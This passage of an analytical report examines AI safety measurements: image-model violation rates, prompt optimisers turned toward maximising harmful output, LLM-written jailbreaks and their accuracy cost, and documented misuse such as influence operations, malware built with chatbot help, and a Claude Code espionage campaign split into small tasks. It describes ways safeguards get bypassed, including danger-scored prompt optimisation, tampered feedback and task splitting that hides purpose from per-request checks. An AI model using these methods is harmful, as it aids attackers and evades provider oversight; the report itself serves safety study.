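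The low final rates also depend on the judge model, which marked 2,427 of the instant images and 6,480 of the thinking images as acceptable. If it was wrong about 1% of them, and the filters missed those images too, another 24 violating images would have got through in instant mode and another 65 in thinking mode, roughly doubling both rates. The judge may also have counted some harmless images as violations.

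A prompt that returns eight images gives an attacker eight attempts. If each image independently had a 0.84% chance of being a violating image that got through, the chance of at least one would be about 6.5%. The true figure is probably lower because images from one prompt tend to share a subject and style. A person in instant mode can also get eight attempts by asking eight times, but that takes more effort and gives the provider more chances to notice.

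Finally, the table does not show how many harmless images the filters would have blocked. A filter can reach high recall by blocking almost everything, so without this number it is hard to judge whether OpenAI could close the remaining gap simply by making the filters stricter.

### Images 2.5 and 2.6

OpenAI replaced the April model within five months. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026), published on September 8, presents two versions for developers. Flare is the faster default, and Sunburst is slower but gives more precise control over edits. The announcement doesn't mention thinking mode, and Sunburst's slower generation is no reason to assume that it does the same kind of research as that mode.

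OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) compares the two new models with Images 2.0 on prompts written to produce violations, but it doesn't report thinking mode separately either.

| | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Both new models produced safe images significantly more often than Images 2.0. The share of unsafe images shown to users also fell for both, but neither drop was statistically significant. Flare made more safe images than Sunburst but also let slightly more unsafe ones through. Thinking mode showed a similar but stronger pattern.

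OpenAI doesn't specify which mode of Images 2.0 it used as the baseline. It was probably instant mode, because the blocked and shown columns add up to 24.7%, which is much closer to instant mode's 22.0% in April than to thinking mode's 6.7%. This is only a guess, because the prompts may have changed and some of the blocked requests might have led to harmless pictures. For the same reasons, the increase from 0.87% in April to 1.64% here doesn't show that Images 2.0 got worse.

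Unlike the April card, the September card also breaks the results down by category. On sexual prompts, Sunburst produced a safe image 10.4% of the time, and the safeguards blocked nearly all the rest. On political prompts, it produced a safe image 90.4% of the time. Unsafe images were shown most often for prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, at rates of 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, compared with 2.45% for Images 2.0. If thinking mode's results varied this much between categories, its 6.7% average could include some where it helped very little.

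Some categories are too small to support conclusions. The rate of unsafe images shown for extremism fell from 2.56% to zero in both new models, but the percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, so the whole improvement may be one image.

OpenAI released another version on November 4. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card covering the new model's safety evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now make 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one image in 100,000 came from a prompt like those in the April test, and 0.87% of those images were violations that got through, users would receive about 350 violating images a week. The one in 100,000 is an invented figure, since OpenAI stresses that its test prompts don't represent normal use.

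### Diagrams that could help a novice

OpenAI also tested whether Images 2.0 could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. DALL·E 3 had posed little risk because its diagrams were full of errors. For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts for images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins, and asked a bioweapons expert to review the results. In a few cases, the expert judged the images accurate enough that they could give a novice uplift.

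OpenAI responded by applying the safeguards it would use for a model with "High" capability in biology, a level defined in its Preparedness Framework for tracking severe risks. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and its safety model checks every input and output against that policy. OpenAI tested this check on 772 images in the risk category and found its recall and precision comparable to those of its text filters, though it doesn't report either figure. It also monitors for repeated misuse and suspends some accounts.

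OpenAI reports the biology finding for Images 2.0 as a whole and doesn't separate the results by mode. Thinking mode could have contributed, because a mode that can look things up should make fewer scientific errors, but OpenAI doesn't attribute the finding to it in the card. The finding also rests on an expert's judgement, since OpenAI describes no test with novices.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI instead took questions from its tests of text models, had the image model draw its working and a final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the High threshold in biology, but OpenAI kept the stricter safeguards. That seems sensible, since a model could score below the threshold on exam-style questions and still occasionally draw a diagram as accurate as the ones that worried the expert in April.

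## Prompt optimisers and harmful objectives

A prompt optimiser tries different wordings and scores the target model's output for each, whereas DALL·E 3's rewriter reworded each request with no way to check whether the picture improved. Developers mostly run optimisers before launch, often to write the system prompt sent with every request, so a single run can affect every user.

Researchers built prompt optimisers to improve performance on tasks like maths and fact-checking. But these tools will optimise prompts for anything that someone can score, including harm. Safety can also suffer when the score doesn't measure it.

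### The optimisation loop

Suppose a library wants a language model to sort incoming emails into four groups: loans, room bookings, complaints and everything else. A librarian sorts 100 old emails by hand, and the optimiser uses 50 of them for its search. The starting prompt, "Sort this email", gets 31 of the 50 right.

In the first round, a second model, called the proposer, writes four new wordings. They get 30, 33, 35 and 38 right, so the optimiser keeps the last one, which lists the four groups by name. Most of its 12 mistakes are complaints about room bookings. The proposer writes three versions of a rule to cover them. With these added, the prompt gets 37, 41 and 44 right, and the optimiser stops with a score of 88%.

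On the 50 emails held back from the search, the winning prompt gets only 41 right, or 82%. A drop like this is normal because the best score in a search is often partly luck. If an optimiser tried ten prompts that were each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the best of them would score about 88% on a set of 50 emails. Careful developers therefore report results on examples that weren't used in the search.

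In symbols, the optimiser looks for the prompt p that maximises

(1/n) × Σ μ(M(p, xᵢ)).

M is the target model, xᵢ is one of the n test inputs, and μ is the score for the model's output. For the library, μ is 1 if the email is sorted correctly and 0 if not. The winning prompt would score just as high if it also made the model copy people's home addresses into its output.

### Six optimisers

Later optimisers differ in how they generate new wordings and which ones they keep. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which uses a language model to generate possible instructions for a task from a few examples. By default, APE tests 50 candidates and keeps the best. On 24 small language tasks, such as making words plural, its instructions averaged 0.810, against 0.749 for human-written ones. Most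 of the benefit came from choosing among many initial candidates. Generating variations on the best ones added little, and quality levelled off after about three rounds.

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented OPRO, a method that shows the proposer previous prompts with their scores, ordered from worst to best, and asks for a better one. The table gives some of their results for Google's PaLM 2-L model on school maths problems.

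| Instruction | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way" (opening of a longer instruction found by APE) | 58.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" (written by researchers) | 71.8% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" (found by OPRO) | 80.2% |

APE found its instruction using InstructGPT, where the instruction beat "Let's think step by step" by 43.0% to 40.7%. On the same set of problems, it lost by 13 points on PaLM 2-L, so a wording that works best on one model can be a poor choice for another.

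Many products chain several model calls, for example one to write a search query and another to answer from the results. *DSPy* (2023) presents a programming framework for such products, in which the developer describes the steps and supplies a way to score the output, and the software works out the prompts. This made prompt optimisation a routine part of building a product rather than a research project.

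*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPRO, an optimiser added to DSPy that tunes a prompt's instructions and worked examples together. MIPRO finds examples by running the program and keeping the runs that score well. It then tests combinations of instructions and examples on small batches and uses a statistical model to predict which other combinations are worth trying.

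MIPRO beat the other methods on five of seven tasks, by up to 13 percentage points. Good examples usually helped more than good instructions. The exception was a task with unusual rules for formatting answers, which a few examples could not convey. DSPy's documentation describes the current version, MIPROv2, in similar terms, and says developers can feed its output back in for another round.

A score shows how well a prompt did but not why. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses written criticism as feedback. One model explains what was wrong with an answer and how the prompt should change, and the optimiser revises the prompt accordingly. With criticism from GPT-4o, TextGrad raised the weaker GPT-3.5's accuracy at counting objects from 77.8% to 91.9%. A DSPy optimiser that only chose examples reached 84.9%. The two methods tied on word sorting and school maths.

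*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also uses written feedback but changes how prompts are selected. An optimiser that always builds on the current best prompt can get stuck, so GEPA also keeps prompts that do best on particular test cases. In the library example, GEPA would keep a prompt that was mediocre overall as a possible starting point for later versions if it were the only one that recognised a sarcastic complaint.

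The researchers compared GEPA with other optimisers on six tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Optimiser | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting prompts) | 53.0 |
| Trace | 56.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 65.2 |

GEPA's own developers ran this comparison, but they gave each optimiser roughly the same number of test runs. Some failures do not show in the averages. For example, on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, MIPROv2's prompts reduced the share of competition maths problems solved from 27.3% to 20.0%.

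The GEPA runs behind the table cost only $86 in total, so money is unlikely to stop anyone from using an optimiser. Prompts that GEPA found with Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points when reused unchanged. They transferred between models much better than the APE instruction did. If the same held for harmful goals, the company behind the second model would see only the finished prompt and none of the search.

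SIMBA, another DSPy optimiser, focuses on inputs that the model gets right only some of the time. The testing tool DeepEval has its own version, and its documentation page, *SIMBA*, explains that consistent successes and failures reveal little about a prompt. SIMBA compares a good run with a bad run on the same input and uses the difference to rewrite the instructions or add a worked example. DSPy's default settings allow up to eight rounds of this.

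### Improvers that rewrite once

One-pass prompt improvers such as Anthropic's have no such loop. They may well produce a better prompt, but they rely on general knowledge of what good prompts look like rather than on tests with the target model.

A one-pass improver gives an attacker less to work with than an optimiser does, because the process ends if the model behind it refuses to work on a harmful prompt. An optimiser counts a refusal as one failed candidate and tries again. If the model proposing new wordings refused nine times out of ten, 50 attempts would still leave about five wordings to test.

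People can close some of this gap by hand. They could run an improver repeatedly, test each version on the target model and keep the best one, which is the same loop with a person doing the scoring. This would be slower, and the company running the improver would receive every request.

### What happens to things the score leaves out

Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem with a harmless goal. They used APE to find instructions that would make a model more truthful, and some of the instructions it selected scored very highly by making the model answer "No comment", which is not false but is of little use. When they counted only answers that were both true and informative, APE's instructions succeeded more than 40% of the time, compared with 30% for an instruction written by people.

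Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA, a prompt optimiser, look for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. They had only to reverse the score and make sure that the prompts still described the task correctly. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10% over 150 attempts. The winning prompt contained some irrelevant trivia, and GPT-5 Mini ended most of its responses by copying out the answer placeholder instead of filling it in. It may still have worked out many of the answers, since the test counted only what appeared at the end.

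The same optimiser can also help protect people. In a test called PUPA, a trusted model acts as a rewriting layer, removing private details from a user's question before sending it to a model the user does not trust. Agrawal and colleagues scored this setup on the quality of the final answer and on how much personal information leaked. GEPA raised the combined score from 78.6 to 94.5 with GPT-4.1 Mini. If the two parts counted equally, the final privacy score must have been at least 89 out of 100, because answer quality could not have exceeded 100.

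### Danger as the score

In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) had three DSPy optimisers (MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA) search for system prompts that would make answers as dangerous as possible. This replaces μ in the formula above with a danger score. They used 150 questions, drawn equally from the JailbreakBench and HarmfulQA test sets.

The judge model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, rated the danger of each answer from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means a completely safe answer, such as a clear refusal. Scores from 0.6 to 0.9 mean practically useful help towards a harmful goal, and higher scores mean detailed, actionable guidance. The table shows the average danger score for each target model.

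| System prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.046 | 0.215 | 0.090 | 0.645 |
| Found by MIPROv2 | 0.103 | 0.581 | 0.746 | 0.704 |
| Found by GEPA | 0.236 | 0.469 | 0.477 | 0.734 |
| Found by SIMBA | 0.347 | 0.623 | 0.792 | 0.774 |

All 12 optimised averages were higher than the model's starting score, and SIMBA's prompts were the most dangerous for every model. With the danger score as h in the report's measure of uplift, U for SIMBA was largest for the two open models, at +0.70 for Qwen3-8B and +0.41 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with +0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and +0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

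An average score of 0.347 could come from very different behaviour. If Claude's refusals scored 0.05 and its harmful answers 0.9, it would have given harmful answers to about 35% of the questions and refused the rest. It could also have answered nearly every question vaguely and scored around 0.35 each time. The first case would be much worse. Shamsi and colleagues give examples of Claude moving from a refusal to specific harmful advice, so at least some answers changed completely.

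### How much the danger scores show

The optimisers changed the system prompt, which ordinary chat users do not control. The results therefore apply most directly to developers who reach a model through an API and to people who run open models themselves. People who run open models can also alter the model's safety training directly, so an optimiser might add little to what they could already do, even though U was largest for Qwen3-8B. Shamsi and colleagues did not compare the optimised prompts with an attacker's best alternative, so V is unknown for all four models.

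The starting prompt already leaned towards answering every question, which may partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.645 before any optimisation. On the judge's scale, that score means practically useful help. Gemini's small increase is therefore not a sign of safety. Its score closed 36% of the gap to the maximum of 1, compared with 32% for Claude.

The judge needs more checking than it got. Shamsi and colleagues reviewed 25 randomly chosen answers and found that the danger scores matched their own judgement. That is fewer than two answers for each of the 16 averages in the table. Even if they agreed with the judge on all 25, the judge could plausibly have been wrong about as many as 11% of all answers.

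The optimisers also used this judge during the search. If GPT-5.1 overrated answers written in a certain style, the optimisers would tend to find prompts that produced that style, and the final scores would repeat the error. Scoring the final answers with a different judge would have helped detect this. GPT-5.1 also rated danger without regard to correctness, so confidently worded but wrong instructions could score as highly as instructions that worked.

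In the main text, Shamsi and colleagues do not give the number of questions behind the final averages or make clear whether those questions were separate from the 150 the optimisers used. If they were the same questions, luck would inflate the scores, as it did in the library example. That could matter for Gemini's smaller gains, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.090 to 0.792.

The paper's own table contradicts its claim that the optimisers rank in a consistent order, with SIMBA first, GEPA second and MIPROv2 third. MIPROv2's prompts scored higher than GEPA's on two of the four models, by 0.11 on Llama and 0.27 on Qwen. MIPROv2 also has the higher average across all four models, at 0.53 to GEPA's 0.48.

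The optimisers also had unequal budgets. GEPA ran on its light setting and MIPROv2 on its medium one, while SIMBA was limited to four rounds. With equal budgets, their ranking might change again.

The most reliable finding is that all three optimisers raised the danger score of all four models. Testing with a fixed set of prompts can therefore miss what someone could achieve by repeatedly adjusting the system prompt. However, all four models date from 2025, so the size of the effect on current models could be quite different.

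### Harm as a side effect

Most developers will never optimise prompts for harmful output. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested whether ordinary goals can also weaken safety. They started with a plain system prompt for a helpful assistant and ran TextGrad for 50 steps, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench as training data and GPT-4.1 as both proposer and target model. They measured the attack success rate on 300 other HarmBench requests.

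The researchers repeated the experiment with different scores. The first was a helpfulness rating from a separate model. They suspected that this rating also rewarded harmlessness, so they tried two others that they expected to depend less on safety. The last score measured harm itself.

| Score the optimiser received | Attack success rate at the start | Highest rate in 50 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
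| Helpfulness | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Alternative helpfulness rating | 0.08 | 0.24 | +0.16 |
| Correctness | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 |
| Harm | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 |

(Some of the changes differ slightly from the other columns because of rounding.)

GPT-4.1 immediately rewrote the system prompt to put safety first when it was given the harmful requests and the first helpfulness score. Replacing that score with correctness, and changing nothing else, led to a prompt that let through more than three times as many attacks as the starting prompt. GPT-4.1's own safety training was evidently not enough to keep the prompts safe.

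In the harm experiment, GPT-4.1 still had instructions to improve helpfulness, but the scores it received measured harm. The prompts changed in ways that raised those scores. Trace, an optimiser that works quite differently from TextGrad, produced a similar increase of 0.45. A developer who buys ratings from an outside service could therefore end up with a dangerous prompt if somebody tampered with that service, even though the developer's own instructions looked fine.

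The table gives the change from the starting prompt to the worst of the 50 steps. Zhao and colleagues chose this measure because optimisation has no standard stopping point, so a developer could stop at any step. This choice makes the helpfulness result more impressive, since a worst-case change of −0.02 means all 50 later prompts were safer than the first.

Reporting the worst step also makes the other results look worse than a typical step. Zhao and colleagues list the average of the score that each run optimised. When that score was harm, it averaged 0.18 with TextGrad and 0.08 with Trace, even though the worst steps reached attack success rates of 0.54 and 0.53. The most dangerous prompts therefore seem to have been exceptions, but an attacker running the optimiser could still choose the most harmful one. A developer optimising for correctness would probably keep the prompt that scored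 best on correctness, and they do not show how harmful that prompt was.

The training data in these four experiments were all harmful requests. Rewarding a model for answering harmful requests correctly is fairly close to rewarding it for answering them at all, which makes the +0.18 less surprising. A company that optimised for correctness on customers' ordinary questions might see a much smaller effect, or none. Still, the experiment shows that optimising for a score chosen without bad intent can weaken safety if the data include enough harmful requests.

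That could happen without anyone at the company noticing. Zhao and colleagues point out that a company may be unable, for privacy reasons, to read the customer requests it uses to improve its prompts. Staff would see the score rise without seeing the requests that led to it.

### A defence against tampered feedback

Outsiders can also mislead an optimiser by planting false feedback in the data it reads. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, this raised the worst-case attack success rate by 0.23. Marking where each user's text begins and ends cut that increase to 0.07. The markers help the proposer distinguish that text from genuine feedback.

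The markers add a little text to each prompt but did not reduce performance. With them, the average helpfulness score was 0.61, the same as in the run without tampering, compared with 0.57 under attack without the markers. The defence was only partial, because the attack success rate still rose above its starting level, which it never did without tampering. Zhao and colleagues also do not report testing the defence against attackers who know about the markers and adapt to them.

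They suggest that developers could use several independent scores and investigate large disagreements. This would help against a compromised rating service, where markers would do nothing because the false numbers arrive through the proper channel. They also suggest watching for an unexplained dip in the score, like the fall from 0.61 to 0.57. A change that small could easily have an innocent cause, so it would be better treated as a reason to look more closely than as an alarm.

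### Putting safety into the score

An optimiser keeps whatever raises its score, so it reliably preserves safety only if losing safety lowers that score. This explains why GPT-4.1 stayed safe under a helpfulness rating that also rewarded harmlessness, but not under a correctness rating. It also explains how GEPA could improve a privacy tool in one experiment and severely worsen a model's maths results in another.

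The target model's training still limits what an optimiser can achieve. Even SIMBA's prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 received less than half the danger score of its prompt for Qwen3-8B. Good safety training can therefore make up for part of what the score being optimised leaves out, but a developer who relies on it for this leaves less protection against attackers.

A simple remedy is to subtract a penalty for harm:

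score = quality − λ × harm.

Here λ sets how much quality the developer would give up to avoid a given amount of harm. Suppose prompt A has a quality of 0.80 and gives harmful answers to 2% of harmful test requests, while prompt B has a quality of 0.88 and gives harmful answers to 10%.

| | Quality | Harm | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
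| Prompt B | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

With λ at 0.5, the optimiser picks the more harmful prompt despite the penalty. Once λ passes 1, it picks the less harmful one. A developer who doesn't want to trade harm against quality could instead reject any wording that is more harmful than the starting prompt, however much it improves quality.

Both methods need harmful requests in the test data. If a company tested its prompts only on ordinary customer emails, measured harm would be close to zero for all of them, and the penalty would rarely affect the choice. The number of harmful requests matters too. With 50 of them, prompts A and B would give about one and five harmful answers, a difference that could easily be chance. With 300, as in Zhao and colleagues' test set, the counts would be about 6 and 30.

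## Attacks written by language models, in tests and in documented misuse

A capable language model can write attacks on another model with much less preparation than a prompt optimiser, which needs test data, a score and some setup. Researchers have been measuring how often such attacks work since at least 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published accounts of people who used their chatbots to write prompts or plan work for other AI systems. The tests mostly show whether a target model answered, while the company accounts describe what people did with the answers but have no comparison group.

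### How often the attacks succeed

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) showed that one language model could write working jailbreaks for another. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, can do this with little or no human help. An updated survey, *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), reports an overall success rate of 97.14% for reasoning models.

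In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They found that more capable models are better attackers, but that attack success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025), automated attempts succeeded more often than manual ones on most challenges, although people sometimes did better on those that required creativity.

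### What the success rates leave out

Automated attackers can make far more attempts than people, often by orders of magnitude. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives this as one reason why human and automated success rates are hard to compare. In a hypothetical example, a person who succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, while a program that succeeds on only 0.5% has a 99% chance over 1,000 attempts. If the program finishes within an hour, it may be the better attacker despite its lower success rate per attempt.

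Open red-teaming competitions attract many beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average human entrant is much weaker than a skilled attacker. A developer who wants to know what a determined expert could do should look at the best entrants.

An overall success rate can also combine the results of several attacker models. A rate of 97% could come from one model that nearly always succeeds, or from four that each succeed on 60% of requests, if their successes are independent and the test counts a request as answered when any of the four gets through. Someone with access to only one of those four would succeed much less often than the overall rate suggests.

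Mistakes by the judge model add up in the same way. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 3% of refusals and empty answers as successes, and an attacker keeps trying until the judge reports a success. The chance of at least one false success in 20 attempts is about 46%, even if the target only ever refuses or gives empty answers. These mistakes are hard to find because, as *The Jailbreak Tax* notes, it takes expertise to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Red teaming also has no standard definition of success, according to *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025), so two teams could report very different rates for the same attack.

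The result on capability means that a success rate applies to a particular pair of attacking and target models and goes out of date when either one changes. An attacker with only a small free model would probably do badly against the strongest commercial ones. But the survey that gives the 97.14% figure also reports that specially trained models with only about a billion parameters have jailbroken much larger ones. General capability is therefore an imperfect guide to how dangerous an attacking model is.

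### How much worse the answers get

The largest gap in these rates is the quality of the answers. To measure it, *The Jailbreak Tax* used questions with known answers. The researchers took harmless maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions and made models refuse them, either through instructions or through extra training. They then attacked the models and compared the answers with what the same models could normally do. The tax is the share of accuracy lost, counting only the questions the model answered:

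tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy.

The attack from the 2023 demonstration caused one of the largest drops in accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, normally solved 93.9% of school maths problems, but under this attack it solved only about 8% of the ones it answered, a relative drop of about 91%. Some other attacks reduced accuracy by almost nothing. An attack's success rate did not predict how much it reduced accuracy.

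The attacks that degraded answers the most were ones that substantially changed the request. This suggests that the rewriting caused some of the degradation by losing or altering part of the problem. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did the rewriting, and a more capable model might have kept the problem intact.

The newer measurements by Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, led to different conclusions.

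| | *The Jailbreak Tax* | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | Three sizes of Llama 3.1, and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Attacks | 8, of which 3 used a model to rephrase requests | 28, none of which needed a model to write them |
| Loss of accuracy | Up to 92% | 33.1% on average for Haiku 4.5, 7.7% for Opus 4.6 |
| Do stronger models lose less? | No | Yes |
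| Do harder questions suffer more? | No clear link | Probably |

The relative losses, 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6, make the gap between the models look slightly larger than it is. In percentage points, Haiku 4.5 lost 20.4 and Opus 4.6, the stronger model, lost 7.1. Opus's loss was therefore about a third of Haiku's in absolute terms, compared with less than a quarter in relative terms.

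Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each attack, as a persistent attacker might, which lowers the measured loss of capability. Their attacks also did not rely on a weak model's rewording. Both choices bring the test closer to what a skilled person could do, so their figures are the better guide to current risk. They recommend that companies stop relying on jailbreaks to make a model less capable, and this advice is somewhat more credible because it makes their employer's products look less safe.

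Some loss remains on harder work. Across all five models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on questions needing the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those needing the least. In a preliminary test on a multi-step agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety refusals lost 40% on average. An attacker may therefore lose a lot on a long piece of work but very little when seeking a fact.

Uplift depends heavily on the size of the tax. In an invented example, a model answers 5% of plain harmful requests with an average usefulness of 0.8, so average harm is 0.04. An attack then raises the share answered, which is the attack success rate, to 95%. If the attack also reduces usefulness by 90%, average harm rises only to about 0.08. If it reduces usefulness by 8%, average harm rises to about 0.70.

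No measurement here pairs a strong writer model with a strong target model. The large losses occurred when a weak model wrote the attacks, and the small ones came from attacks that didn't need a model to write them. A capable rewriter that produces clear prose would probably cause a loss closer to 8% than to 90%, but this has not been established.

### Developers who attack their own models

Developers, like attackers, use language models to generate attacks because it saves labor. Manual red teaming takes skilled people, planning and a lot of time, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adds that human testers can be inconsistent and miss some routes of attack. Developers can also rerun an automated test every time the model changes.

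In outline, a developer has one model write harmful requests and sends them to the model under test. A judge scores the answers, and people check a sample of its decisions. The developer can then use the failures to train the model or its safety filters. Finally, the developer tests again with attacks that were not used in training, because repeating the old ones would show only that the model now refuses attacks it has already seen.

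In OpenAI's tests of DALL·E 3 at launch, for example, prompts written by GPT-4 produced no public figures, while prompts from real users still produced a few. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it also fits a common worry that models tend to write more obvious test requests than people do.

Panfilov and colleagues' result suggests that if the attacking model is much weaker than the model under test, a low success rate may reflect a poor attacker rather than a safe model. Developers have some advantages over outsiders because they can attack with their strongest unreleased model and make as many attempts as they like without being banned. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* argues that automation should support human testers instead of replacing them, partly because testers need practice to build skill.

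### Prompts written for other generators

The clearest documented case of prompt rewriting for harm is an influence operation from Russia that OpenAI calls "Stop News". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how the operation used ChatGPT to make short propaganda videos for audiences in Africa. The operators pasted in a long Russian text and asked for a video script. In the most elaborate cases, they then cut the script into two-sentence pieces, asked ChatGPT to write a video prompt for each piece, and had the whole script translated into French. The prompts were apparently meant for another company's video model, though OpenAI could not confirm which.

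Like DALL·E 3's rewriter, ChatGPT turned a short text into a description that a generator could use, but here the operators ran the rewriting step themselves. OpenAI could see the political script but not the finished video. The company behind the video model would have seen only a series of scene descriptions, which might have looked harmless.

The translation may have helped the group more than the prompts did. One video's French caption had a mistake that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation, and OpenAI took this as a sign that nobody with good French had checked the caption. The operators could probably have described a scene in two sentences on their own, but they may not have been able to write a French script.

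Better prompts may have made the operation's videos look better, but the videos reached few people. OpenAI looked at a YouTube channel and a TikTok channel that featured an AI newsreader, and each had about 1,900 followers. The YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, and OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared them or that the media had picked them up.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for paying clients. Its operator used Claude to write prompts for image generators and to evaluate the resulting images. An optimisation loop needs both steps, but Anthropic does not say that Claude revised prompts after seeing the images. The operator's more important use of Claude was to decide when each account should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The accounts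 engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of the content went viral. Writing image prompts was a small part of the operation, which could have continued without it.

### Help with text and code

Most documented misuse involves ordinary assistance. In a recruitment scam aimed at job seekers in Eastern Europe, the operators gave Claude messages in poor English and asked for versions that a native speaker might have written. The messages were meant for people rather than another model, so this is not a rewriting layer in this report's sense. Anthropic did not confirm that anyone fell for the messages.

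The same publication describes a case closer to the fear about novices. A person with limited coding skills began with simple scripts and ended up with a malware builder that had a graphical interface, plus a toolkit that included facial recognition. Claude wrote and improved the code over many exchanges. Anthropic judged that the result was beyond the person's own ability but did not confirm that anyone had used the malware. The uplift in what this person could make seems real, but it came from the model's ability to program, and a prompt rewriter would have added little.

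Some Russian-speaking malware developers were more skilled. ChatGPT refused their direct requests, so they asked for pieces of code that each had innocent uses, and OpenAI thinks they probably assembled the pieces elsewhere. Many of their requests needed deep knowledge of Windows. They also had to know which pieces they needed and how to fit them together, planning that a beginner cannot do. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them abilities they could not have got from public sources.

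A planner might do that part of the work for a beginner. A user would need much less knowledge if a product broke a goal into pieces and requested each one separately. The section on deep research agents considers whether current ones do this with harmful goals.

### An espionage campaign split into small tasks

In September 2025, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Accounts differ on who divided the attacks into the small tasks given to the agent. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, writes that the human operators did. According to *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*, from the trade site eSecurity Planet, people set high-level goals and the AI worked out the tasks by itself.

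Both versions may be true, since the operators could have designed the campaign's stages and the agent could have worked out the steps within each. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes autonomous operations with human supervision, which fits either version.

Who split the work into tasks affects how much uplift the planning gave. If people did it, they supplied the expertise and the agent supplied mainly labour, but if the agent did it, it also replaced some of that expertise. Splitting also makes each task reveal less about the overall purpose, so a safety check on single requests has less information to use.

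In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave risk scores from 0 to 100 to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. The espionage group scored 100, yet it used only 30 of the catalogue's techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores. The researchers concluded that the group stood out because it had built software that let the agent chain the stages together with little human help.

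In this data, an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. One would expect a weak correlation if AI were making up for missing skill, but selection could also produce it. Beginners who failed may never have come to Anthropic's attention, and leaving them out would make skill look less important than it is.

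By 2026, there was less doubt that AI could do the splitting. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators whose lead agent divided the work of scouting and exploiting networks among many other agents running at once. Two members were computing undergraduates, but they were not novices, since one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

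### Faster and cheaper, with familiar methods

The attacks in Anthropic's 2026 cases relied on well-known weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, but they took less effort than before. One French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14 of them. Anthropic believes such campaigns would previously have needed a team. That is an investigator's estimate, since nobody knows what the activist could have done without AI. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were the most notable it had found.

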